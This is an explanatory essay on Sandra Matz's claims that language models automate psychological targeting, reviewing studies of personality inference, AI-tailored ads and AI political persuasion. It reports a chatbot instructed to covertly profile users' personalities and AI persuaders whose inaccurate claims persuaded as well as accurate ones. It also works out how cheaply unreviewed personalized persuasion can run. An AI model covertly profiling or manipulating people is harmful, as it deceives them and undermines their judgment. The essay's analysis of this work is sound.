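# Sandra Matz on AI-enabled manipulation and the automation of psychological targeting

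## What psychological targeting is and why Matz says AI makes it cheap

Psychological targeting means inferring people's psychological traits from their data and using those traits to influence them. A retailer might use it to sell makeup, a health service to get people to exercise, and a political campaign to win votes. Many people know the idea through Cambridge Analytica, the British consulting firm that used Facebook data to target political advertising at American voters around the 2016 election.

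Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, studies human behavior through large sets of digital data. She ran some of the first large field experiments on psychological targeting and wrote *Mindmasters* (2025), a book about it for general readers. Her recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write and converse after being trained on large amounts of text. Matz argues that these models remove the labor that made psychological targeting expensive.

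Matz divides psychological targeting into two stages, reading the person and influencing the person. In the first, an algorithm infers someone's personality, values, politics, desires and fears from raw data. In the second, whoever has those inferences uses them to choose what news, products or services the person sees. Matz finds the second stage more interesting because it can "potentially change the course of your life", as she told Cox (2025) in *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*. In *Mindmasters*, she compares psychological targeting to life in the small German village where she grew up, where neighbors knew each other's habits and worries and could use that knowledge to help or to meddle.

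### From a data trail to a personality score

Psychological targeting draws on the digital footprint, the data a person leaves by using technology. Matz divides this data into two kinds. "Identity claims" are things people share on purpose to show who they are, such as posts, playlists and the accounts they follow. "Behavioral residue" is what they leave without thinking about it, such as card payments, searches and the phone's location log. Someone who worries about profiling can stop posting, but would have to give up their phone and bank card to stop leaving behavioral residue.

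Researchers mostly use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, to describe the people whose data they analyze. Openness is a preference for novelty over convention, and conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline. Extraversion is a tendency to seek company and excitement, agreeableness is warmth and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and low mood. Each person gets a score on every trait, usually from a questionnaire.

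A model learns to predict those scores from examples. Between 2007 and 2012 a Facebook app called myPersonality gave its users a real personality test, and many of them donated their Likes and posts to research along with their results. In its simplest form, a model built on such data is a weighted sum:

predicted extraversion = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the person has liked a particular page and 0 otherwise. Each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the sums are as close as possible to the questionnaire scores, so "Making People Laugh" would get a positive weight for extraversion and "Stargate" a negative one. For posts, the x's are word counts instead. Researchers then test the formula on new people and report the correlation r between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

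In *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist van der Linden describes the best-known result of this kind, which Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published in 2013. They used data from about 58,000 volunteers with some 170 Likes each. Their model predicted gender correctly 93 percent of the time. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.30 for agreeableness and 0.29 for conscientiousness.

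A correlation of 0.4 is easy to overrate. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the model puts a given person on the correct side of the average is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is 63 percent at r = 0.40 and 59 percent at r = 0.29, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. (Van der Linden's rough conversion gives higher figures, 67 to 73 percent.) Kosinski and Stillwell also found that their algorithm needed ten Likes to judge a person more accurately than a work colleague did, and about 300 to do better than a spouse. That is striking, though it partly reflects how poorly people judge one another.

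### The 2017 Facebook experiments

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran real advertising campaigns to test whether such weak signals are good enough to sell anything. Facebook let advertisers target users by Likes but not by personality. So the researchers looked up which pages had the most extraverted and most introverted fans in the myPersonality data, and bought ads aimed at people who had liked those pages, using one Like per person in place of a whole profile.

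The first campaign ran for a week for a British beauty retailer and targeted only women. Some ads were aimed at extraverts ("Dance like nobody is watching") and others at introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"), and the team showed each kind to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. Users who got a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as users who got a mismatched one, although they were no more likely to click. Matching ads led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached and mismatched ads to about 10, a difference of one sale for every 19,000 people. That can still be worthwhile for an advertiser, since a purchase through the extraverted ads cost £8.32 among extraverts and £15.93 among introverts.

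A second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 users, and those shown a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those shown a mismatched one. Nearly all of this effect came from the low-openness audience, who installed at a rate of 0.96 percent after the matching ad and 0.41 percent after the mismatched ad. In the high-openness audience, the mismatched ad did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

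The third campaign, for a puzzle game, is the weakest test. The team found that the game's existing target audience leaned introverted and replaced the company's loud advertisement ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. Installs rose from 0.32 to 0.37 percent of the people reached. But the main comparison included only one audience, so the calmer text may have been better for any audience, and Matz and colleagues had to rely on supplementary analysis to argue otherwise.

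Dean Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2018, in a letter to the journal that had published the study. Facebook's software favors the people it predicts will respond to each ad, rather than showing the ad to a random sample of the chosen audience. The women who saw the extraverted ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the introverted one in ways unrelated to the experiment. Matz and her co-authors replied that this optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had already found that the effects in the first two campaigns held after controlling for age, and for gender too in the crossword campaign.

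The crossword figures give the objection some support. In the high-openness audience, the two ads reached similar numbers of people (29,277 and 27,763), and matching made no significant difference. The large effect appeared in the low-openness audience, where the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the other only 8,926. Delivery there was far from an even random split, though uneven reach doesn't prove that the two groups differed. The 2017 study is decent evidence that a campaign built this way sells more, but weaker evidence that psychological fit was the cause or that the effect is as large as 1.54.

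### The argument in six premises

People wrote all of those advertisements. That is the starting point for Matz's claim about AI, which comes down to six steps:

1. Psychological targeting needs a profile of the person and a message that fits the profile.
2. Machine learning automated the profile.
3. People still had to write the messages.
4. Language models now write them at almost no cost.
5. Messages that fit a person persuade more than messages that don't.
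6. So influence at scale becomes cheap for anyone who has the data.

Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, call the double task in premise 1 the "identification-customization" challenge. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by other researchers, describes the same two burdens, profiling individuals and writing messages for them, as basic limits on microtargeting (sending different messages to individuals or narrow groups chosen using data about them). It adds the lack of dialogue as a third limit.

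The first four premises concern labor and cost, so checking them doesn't require knowing whether the messages work. Premise 1 is true of psychological targeting more or less by definition, but not of effective advertising in general. Facebook's delivery software learns who responds to an ad but not why, and an advertiser with access to it may have little use for a personality profile.

Premise 3 describes the 2017 campaigns correctly, but writing their ads was little work. The beauty retailer's campaign used ten ads for three million people. Relying on human writers becomes a real constraint only when a campaign requires a different message for each person or for very many small groups.

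### Reading personality with a language model

Premise 2 was true before language models, but someone first had to collect questionnaire scores and digital footprints from thousands of people to fit the weights. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) tested whether a general-purpose model could be used without that step. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook posts of each of 1,000 myPersonality users, in batches of 20, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, without providing any examples to learn from.

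The average correlation with the users' own questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. A model trained specifically for the task had reached 0.37 in earlier work. The first 20 posts contained much of the signal. For 68 of the users, the researchers also had ratings from Facebook friends, which correlated with the self-ratings at about 0.30, so GPT-4 matched the self-ratings roughly as well as a friend filling in a ten-item form. Both models systematically rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the people rated themselves, and on several traits their scores were further off for men than for women.

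Unlike a collection of old posts, a chatbot can ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot running on GPT-4. They instructed the chatbot to work out some participants' Big Five traits without letting them notice, to get to know others, and to be a helpful assistant to the rest. GPT-4 then scored each participant's traits from the transcript.

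| What the model worked from | Mean r | Chance of the correct side of the average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, model trained for the task | 0.37 | 62% | earlier work, cited by Peters and Matz |
| Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.29 | 59% | Peters and Matz |
| Chat, GPT-4 secretly assessing personality | 0.44 | 65% | Peters and colleagues |
| Chat, GPT-4 getting acquainted | 0.22 | 57% | Peters and colleagues |
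| Chat, GPT-4 as a plain assistant | 0.12 | 54% | Peters and colleagues |

The percentages come from the bell-curve formula given earlier, and the rows come from different groups of people, so small gaps between rows mean little. The gap between the three chat conditions is large, though. The paper's most worrying result is probably that covert probing roughly doubled the correlation compared with friendly conversation, yet participants did not find the probing chatbot consistently less pleasant or natural to talk to.

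Ordinary use revealed much less. In the assistant condition, only four of the ten correlations (five traits, two sets of instructions to users) passed even a lenient test of statistical significance. But the participants were paid to chat, and 15 messages to a 2023 model are a small sample of anyone's life. Peters and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound and expect longer or repeated conversations to reveal more. The 0.12 should not be treated as an upper limit for an assistant in late 2026 that can draw on months of someone's questions. Jacob Teeny, the marketing professor who wrote the 2026 paper with Matz, says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that people write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, which makes chat histories a new source of data for persuaders.

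Research on inferring personality from posts now goes beyond testing whether a single model can do it. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* examines whether different models agree about the same person, whether their ratings hold steady over time, and how well those ratings match self-reports. Agreement and stability matter to anyone who wants to use the scores, but they don't show that the scores are accurate, since several models can make the same mistake.

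In 2024 Matz and her co-authors conceded that personality estimates from digital traces "might contain substantial amounts of prediction error" in real use. This is somewhat at odds with her description, in the interview with Cox, of algorithms that can "decode our minds". At a correlation of r = 0.3, an algorithm is wrong about four times in ten about whether a person is in the upper or lower half of the population on a personality trait.

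An advertiser can tolerate this error, because a campaign only has to be right slightly more often than chance across many people. But the error makes targeting less effective. If the benefit of a fitted message rises in proportion to the person's true trait, then fitting it to an inferred score captures only a fraction r of the benefit of perfect knowledge, or 30% when r = 0.3. Experiments that tailor messages to people's questionnaire answers will therefore tend to overstate how well a campaign would work with only their digital footprints.

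So premise 2 holds if "automated" means cheap and rough. Language models let people without a training set build profiles, but these profiles are not much more accurate than those from older models, at least when they are based on posts.

### What the writing costs

For premise 4, Matz and her colleagues wrote in 2024 that a fully automated system "could operate at nearly no cost" once someone had built it and kept it running. Their experiments tested whether ads and appeals written by ChatGPT persuade people. They did not measure costs, but the claim is easy to check with arithmetic.

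Suppose a campaign wants to send 10,000 people a different 100-word ad each. A human copywriter earns $30 an hour and needs 15 minutes per ad. Assume that a strong commercial model in late 2026 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written, though these aren't any company's list prices. AI companies bill by the token, which is a word fragment, and four tokens make about three words. Each request contains 300 tokens of instructions and profile, and each ad takes 150 tokens.

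| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 10,000 ads | 2,500 hours × $30 | $75,000 |
| Model writes 10,000 ads | 3 million tokens read, 1.5 million written | $52.50 |
| Same, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each ad | 10 million more tokens written | $302.50 |
| Human checks each ad for one minute | 167 hours × $30 | $5,000 |
| Human writes ten ads, one for each end of each Big Five trait | 2.5 hours × $30 | $75 |

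The copywriter costs about 250 to 1,400 times as much as the model. Even if the model's price were ten times what is assumed here, the copywriter would still cost about 25 to 140 times as much. Profiling is also cheap. Reading 200 posts of 17 words for each of the 10,000 people takes about 45 million tokens, which cost about $230. Showing the ads adds about $110 at the rates of the 2017 crossword campaign.

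Premise 4 therefore holds, but two rows of the table qualify it. A company that wants a person to check every ad before it goes out pays $5,000, and the checking costs far more than the writing. Only advertisers who skip this check, through carelessness or malice, get influence at almost no cost.

The other complication is in the last row. A campaign in 2017 would have written ten ads and sorted people into groups, for about the price of the automated version, rather than paying $75,000 for 10,000 separate ads. Compared with that practice, AI saves almost no money. It tailors messages much more closely for the same price, which is worth something only if 10,000 individual messages persuade noticeably better than ten good ones. Teeny told Kellogg Insight in May 2026 that a media feed shaped entirely around one person does not exist yet. Since writing is already this cheap, its cost is unlikely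 to be the obstacle.

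## Whether messages tailored by AI persuade people more

Matz's argument now depends on premise 5, that messages that fit a person persuade more than messages that don't. Researchers can test this in three ways, and it is easy to mistake a result from one test for a result from another:

- A matched message against a mismatched one. An extravert sees an ad written for extraverts or an ad written for introverts.
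- A tailored message against a generic one. The extravert sees the ad for extraverts or an ad written for everyone.
- A tailored message against the best single message. The extravert sees the ad for extraverts or whichever ad works best on the audience as a whole.

Tailoring looks most effective when a matched message is compared with a mismatched one, because a bad fit can put people off. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 11 buy after a matched ad, 10 after a generic ad and 7 after a mismatched one. The matching effect (the extra persuasion that comes from fit) is four sales when measured against the mismatched ad but only one against the generic ad. If a different ad shown to everyone sells to 12, it does better than tailoring. A company deciding whether to tailor needs to compare matched ads with the generic ad or the best single ad, since nobody would send mismatched ads on purpose.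 The first two Facebook campaigns of 2017 compared matched ads with mismatched ones.

### Matz's experiments with ChatGPT

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write the matching messages, using seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total. The work is early by AI standards. It used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with one-sentence prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

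In most of the sub-studies, participants judged several messages and filled in a questionnaire about their personality, morals or politics. The researchers then checked whether people preferred the messages written for their own type. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, although the tests overlap because many used the same people or messages. Openness and extraversion gave the most consistent results, and agreeableness gave none. Tailoring messages about exercise to whether people chase gains or avoid losses had no significant effect.

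The results were weaker when the researchers asked about money. In the preregistered Study 3c, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one speech on climate change, which is closer to how people encounter advertising. Participants rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

Only Study 4 compared tailored ads with generic ones. The team invited back 297 people whose Big Five scores it already had, and GPT-3.5 wrote each of them an ad based on their most unusual trait. When the researchers compared only the first ad each person saw, tailoring raised what people would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117, though the confidence interval almost included zero. When they compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For Nike sneakers, neither comparison gave a significant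 result. These ads also used questionnaire scores. If they had used profiles inferred from people's posts (r = 0.3) instead, the rule of thumb in the previous section would reduce the gain for the Rome trip to between $17 and $35.

In the abstract, Matz and colleagues describe these results as personalized messages beating "non-personalized messages", which is accurate only for Study 4. They are more careful in the discussion, where they write that they can't tell how much of the effect came from matched messages persuading more and how much from mismatched ones persuading less. They also note that every outcome was self-reported, that they had no human-written ads for comparison, and that each message targeted a single trait. When they gave ChatGPT a whole profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message tailored to the whole person.

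Study 1b in the same paper tested whether disclosure weakens the effect of matching ads to personality. The researchers told some participants that GPT-3 had written the ads, and told others that it had also tailored them to personality. Neither disclosure significantly changed the matching effect. With 471 people split across three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest change, and the researchers call this initial evidence. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar result from three studies that added pop-up warnings to political ads.

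Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that people rated ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, though the effect was smaller for ads written by AI. British participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten Facebook ads from 1 to 5 and took a test of openness. Ratings of real political ads fell by 0.07 or 0.08 for each standard deviation of distance between the reader's openness and the ad's. The drop was 0.03 for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit high or low openness, and 0.01 for GPT-3's ads, which just missed statistical significance.

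Simchon and colleagues estimated from a simulation that well-matched ads would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale. The experiments did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about a party or a policy.

### Tailored messages against generic ones

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested all the needed conditions in one experiment. They had GPT-4 write short political messages for 8,587 people. Some messages used the reader's true demographic and political attributes, others used false ones, and the rest used no data about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts call this last kind the "best message", but here it serves as the generic message. The table shows how much each kind raised support for a policy,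 in percentage points, compared with a control group.

| Issue | True attributes | False attributes | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

In the NATO row, messages based on true attributes did almost five points better than those based on false ones, but almost three points worse than the generic message. Without the generic message as a comparison, the NATO result would have looked like a success for microtargeting.

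On average across the issues, tailoring to true attributes did not differ significantly from either alternative. The range for its effect, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about 3.6 points worse than the generic message to about 0.8 points better. So a small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least for GPT-4 with this kind of data. Giving the model more attributes didn't significantly help either.

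Teeny and Matz replied in a letter that the useful question is "when" generative AI can improve personalized persuasion, not "if". They argued that GPT-4 had hardly personalized its messages, and that a null result was to be expected when messages were tailored using simple demographics rather than rich psychological data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the personalization was slight. They added that they had never concluded that AI couldn't improve on generic messages, and that they expected later experiments to find cases where it does. But they found the argument about demographics "puzzling", because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes. Campaigns also have these data but rarely have anyone's personality scores.

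It is fair to ask when tailoring works, but an answer has to predict where it will work. The type of data doesn't seem to be enough for that, because the best result in favor of tailoring also came from plain demographics. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated a social or political question with a human or with GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of moving people toward its side than a human without it. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal winning 64.4 percent of the time, leaving out ties.

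But that comparison changes both who is debating and whether they have the data. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9 percent higher odds than a human, which was not significant. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 by 1.219) gives the effect of the data alone, about 49 percent higher odds. This is a large gain over a generic AI, but with 150 debates per condition it only just reached significance (P = 0.04). How GPT-4 used the information is also unclear, since its arguments were much the same in measured style with and without it. Humans given the same information did no better than those without it.

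Two larger studies found less benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) gave about 3,700 Americans arguments against their own views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Nearly every approach moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 points. A GPT-4 message that drew on the reader's background and views was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

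*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a combined sample large enough to detect a small effect of personalization. In total, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Even the simplest method gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. That information seems more useful to a persuader than age or gender, though it isn't the kind of psychological profile Matz has in mind.

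These experiments also come closest to comparing tailoring with the best single message. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, whoever it was talking to, added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal data. Telling it to use moral reframing, which means presenting an issue in terms of the audience's values, persuaded people less than the plain instruction did. Matz's team had used a version of this technique for its climate speeches.

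The figure of 0.43 may not be the whole value of fitting a message to a person, because a chatbot with no data about someone can still adjust to their replies, so both groups got some tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that gain may come from adjusting to the person, but a conversation also contains more arguments. Argyle and colleagues found that six-turn conversations were no more persuasive than a single message, so it remains unclear how much adjusting mid-conversation helps.

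Advertising shows a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues tested one-line phone ads aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. When 400 people chose between AI-written and human-written ads, they picked the AI's 51.1 percent of the time, roughly a tie. People high in openness rated the AI's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while everyone else rated it 3.71. The match to their personality may have raised their ratings, or open people may like phone ads more. The neuroticism ads did no better with neurotic people than with others.

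In a second experiment with 800 people, AI-made ads built on general appeals such as authority and popularity beat human-made ones by 59.1 to 40.9 percent. The second experiment also used AI-generated images and far newer models than the GPT-3.5 used in the first, and these changes, rather than the lack of tailoring, could explain why AI did better.

### How AI beats expert persuaders

AI can be very persuasive without a profile. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched thousands of people with either a recent AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation about British policy. They told the models to persuade by providing information, and did not test tailoring. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. Its lead was 5.6 points over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional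 canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, four of them world champions. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters they had coached fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

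The slowdown changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result is still relevant to premise 5, because if these models had a special talent for reading people, they would probably have kept some of their lead at human pace. Consistent with this, human persuaders who said they relied on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

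### From experiments to real campaigns

All of these effects were measured in people who agreed to take part in a study, and the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

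Getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, so a campaign may gain more from reaching more people than from better wording. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) add that AI-written messages for opposing sides could cancel each other out. But they also point out that cheap messages in large numbers could have an effect even if each one is no more persuasive than one written by a person, partly because repetition makes claims more believable.

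In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz classify studies by the personal data they use, how complex the tailoring is and how the message reaches people, which helps show what researchers haven't tested. According to Kellogg Insight, most studies so far have targeted a single trait. Tailoring to several traits at once could work better, or it could backfire if people find it creepy. The medium, the interactivity and the number of repeated messages may also matter.

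The framework shows a larger gap in the AI experiments described here. Every test of tailoring relied on what participants reported about themselves. None used a digital footprint to produce an AI-written message and then measured a real purchase or vote, and none exposed people to tailored messages over weeks or months. Matz's strongest claims are about this combination, so the evidence doesn't refute them. But it also doesn't support the summary in Kellogg Insight that individualized messages generally beat generic ones. The same article acknowledges that, for now, AI is more useful for choosing whom to show an ad than for personalizing the text.

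### What survives if tailoring adds little

The premises about labor and cost hold, as does a weak form of premise 5. Matched messages often persuade people more than mismatched ones, but their advantage over a good generic message is probably small with the kinds of data researchers have tried.

Premise 6, that influence at scale becomes cheap for anyone who has the data, needs more revision. Influence does become cheap, but persuaders without the data are almost as persuasive. Personal profiles therefore matter less than Matz suggests, and her worry about scale applies to more actors than she describes.

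Whether tailoring is worth paying for depends on the audience. At the prices assumed in the previous section, showing an ad to 10,000 people costs about $110, and writing each of them a separate ad adds $52.50. A tailored ad therefore has to work about 48 percent better than a generic one, or the advertiser should spend the extra money showing the generic ad to more people. If the advertiser also has to build the profiles, for another $230, the tailored ad must work more than three times as well. The gain of 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments was only about 5 percent of the effect of a plainly instructed chatbot. With a model at a tenth of the price, the gain needed to cover the writing alone would also be about 5 percent. And a campaign that needs to reach a few thousand particular voters can't make up for a weaker ad by showing it to other people, so even a small gain may be worth the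 money.

Matz's argument also covers who sees a message, not only how it is worded. Psychological targeting includes deciding who sees a loan offer, a diet product or a news story. The experiments described here assigned people to messages at random or showed everyone the same set, so they provide almost no evidence about how much power that choice gives.

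## What Matz fears for personal choice, democracy and mental health

Matz fears manipulation, not influence in general. In IMD's *The ethics of digital persuasion* (2025), she calls psychological targeting a tool and describes using it to help people reach their own goals. Her concern therefore depends largely on where influence becomes manipulation.

Manipulation usually means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, rather than giving them reasons they can inspect. Matz does not formally define the term in her interviews and opinion pieces. In *The psychology of data*, an episode of the Rotman Visiting Experts podcast, she talks about customers who feel "exploited and manipulated behind their backs", and says this can happen even when a company is helping them do something they want to do. She uses the word to object both to the secrecy of the influence and to the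 harm it does to the person.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, look instead at how the influence works. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition depends on whether the person ends up better off, since an honest argument can still lead to a bad result. Their definition of manipulation doesn't require secrecy, whereas the one in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) does.

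El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about their body.

### The same technique for saving and for spending

SaverLife is an American nonprofit whose app helps people on low incomes save money. Matz's team wrote messages for its users that appealed to different personality traits. Agreeable users, for example, read that putting money aside would keep their loved ones safe. The goal was to save $100 in a month, a lot for people with less than that in savings.

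The field experiment covered 6,056 users. According to figures Matz gave IMD, 11 percent of those who got tailored messages reached the goal, compared with 7 percent of those who got SaverLife's best generic campaign and 4 percent of those who got no message. The rise from 7 to 11 percent is the roughly 60 percent increase she describes on the podcast Coaching for Leaders.

This is better evidence for tailoring than most of the experiments in the previous section. The study measured what people did with their own money, and it compared tailored messages with a generic one that SaverLife had been improving for years. But the team learned users' traits from questionnaires they had agreed to fill in. If the traits were inferred from posts instead (r = 0.3), the gain would fall from 4 percentage points to about 1.2, by the earlier rule of thumb.

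Now suppose a travel company finds the same agreeable users and tells them that a week at the beach would bring the family together. These users would have to borrow to pay for the trip. The company is using the same technique, targeting the same trait with the same appeal to family.

| Case | Secret? | Misleads or exploits a weakness? | Likely to leave the person worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings message, sent with consent | No | No | No |
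| Savings message, based on a secret profile | Yes | No | No |
| Vacation ad, sent with consent, full cost of the loan stated | No | No | Yes |
| Vacation ad, based on a secret profile, interest left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Matz's remark about trust counts against the secret savings message, even though the message helps. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition clearly covers only the vacation ad that leaves out the interest. Neither the remark nor the definition covers the honest vacation ad, which many people would still dislike. If any appeal to family feeling exploits a weakness, as one could argue, then the savings message does so too. Someone who objects to the honest ad but not to the savings message is objecting to the outcome or to whose goal the message serves, not to manipulation.

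### Personal choice

Matz's simplest worry is about purchases. If messages tailored to people sell more, some of the extra sales will go to people who didn't need the product. Matching ads did sell more in the 2017 beauty campaign, but the researchers didn't measure whether buyers regretted their purchases, so the extra sales alone aren't evidence of harm.

Matz also worries that personal data can be used to deny people opportunities. She told Cox that in some countries, data about someone's spending, mental health or sexual orientation can determine whether they get a loan or a job. This harm doesn't depend on persuasion, so the small effects of tailored wording don't make it less worrying.

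Her newer concern is AI agents, which choose and act on someone's behalf. In Top Traders Unplugged's *The hidden side of data* (2025), she argues that algorithms "are not optimized to take risks," so they keep serving a person's average taste. In her op-ed for Salon (2025), she compares this to an ice cream shop with 31 flavors, where a customer can pick an old favorite or try something new.

A small example shows why avoiding risk has this effect. Suppose someone picks comedies 60 percent of the time, documentaries 25 percent and horror films 15 percent. A system that always recommends a comedy will be right 60 percent of the time, while one that recommends each genre as often as the person picks it will be right only 44.5 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). So a system built to maximize correct guesses will recommend nothing but comedies. If it then learns from what the person watched,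 its estimate of their tastes will skew even further toward comedies.

Matz gave a related explanation for language models in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*. She said the models predict the most likely next word, "and by definition, that's average". This is imprecise, since the most likely option is not the same as the average one, and companies also train chatbots in other ways after they have learned to predict text. Whether the models favor popular choices has to be measured.

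*The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. The first used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o chose between two pages that a user already followed, up to 50 times per user. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalized agent had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their posts. The researchers compared both agents with a random pick from each pair.

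In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 titles from lists of 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for them. This time the personalized agent had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the agents' choices differed from the human comparison. Distinctive choices are unpopular ones. Topical diversity is how evenly the choices are spread across categories, and psychological diversity is how much they vary in the personalities they appeal to.

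| Measure | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalized | Titles, generic | Titles, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | no difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The Facebook effects are small and measured against an odd baseline, a random pick from the pages someone already follows. Such a pick preserves the full spread of a person's tastes, so someone choosing carefully might also look narrow by comparison. The second study instead uses choices people actually made, and its results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Generic agents strongly favored popular titles. Personalized agents picked less popular titles than the people themselves did, though with slightly less psychological variety. So AI agents can make people more alike or make each person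 more predictable, but neither kind of agent did both in this study.

The narrowing was worse when the agent picked one item at a time and when it was given the person's past choices of the same kind. Real shopping and streaming agents will probably have both features. Most of the personalized agents also failed to preserve differences between people, so someone with unusual taste was no more likely than anyone else to get unusual picks.

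The same experiment provides the main reason for doubt. Showing participants the titles in an order chosen by ChatGPT, whether generic or personalized, rather than in random order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Agents may therefore narrow people's choices only when people hand over the decision completely. The study also can't show that anyone's tastes changed, since no participant lived with an agent's picks for months. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint with a similar pattern in creative work, where AI may help individuals but makes their combined output less diverse.

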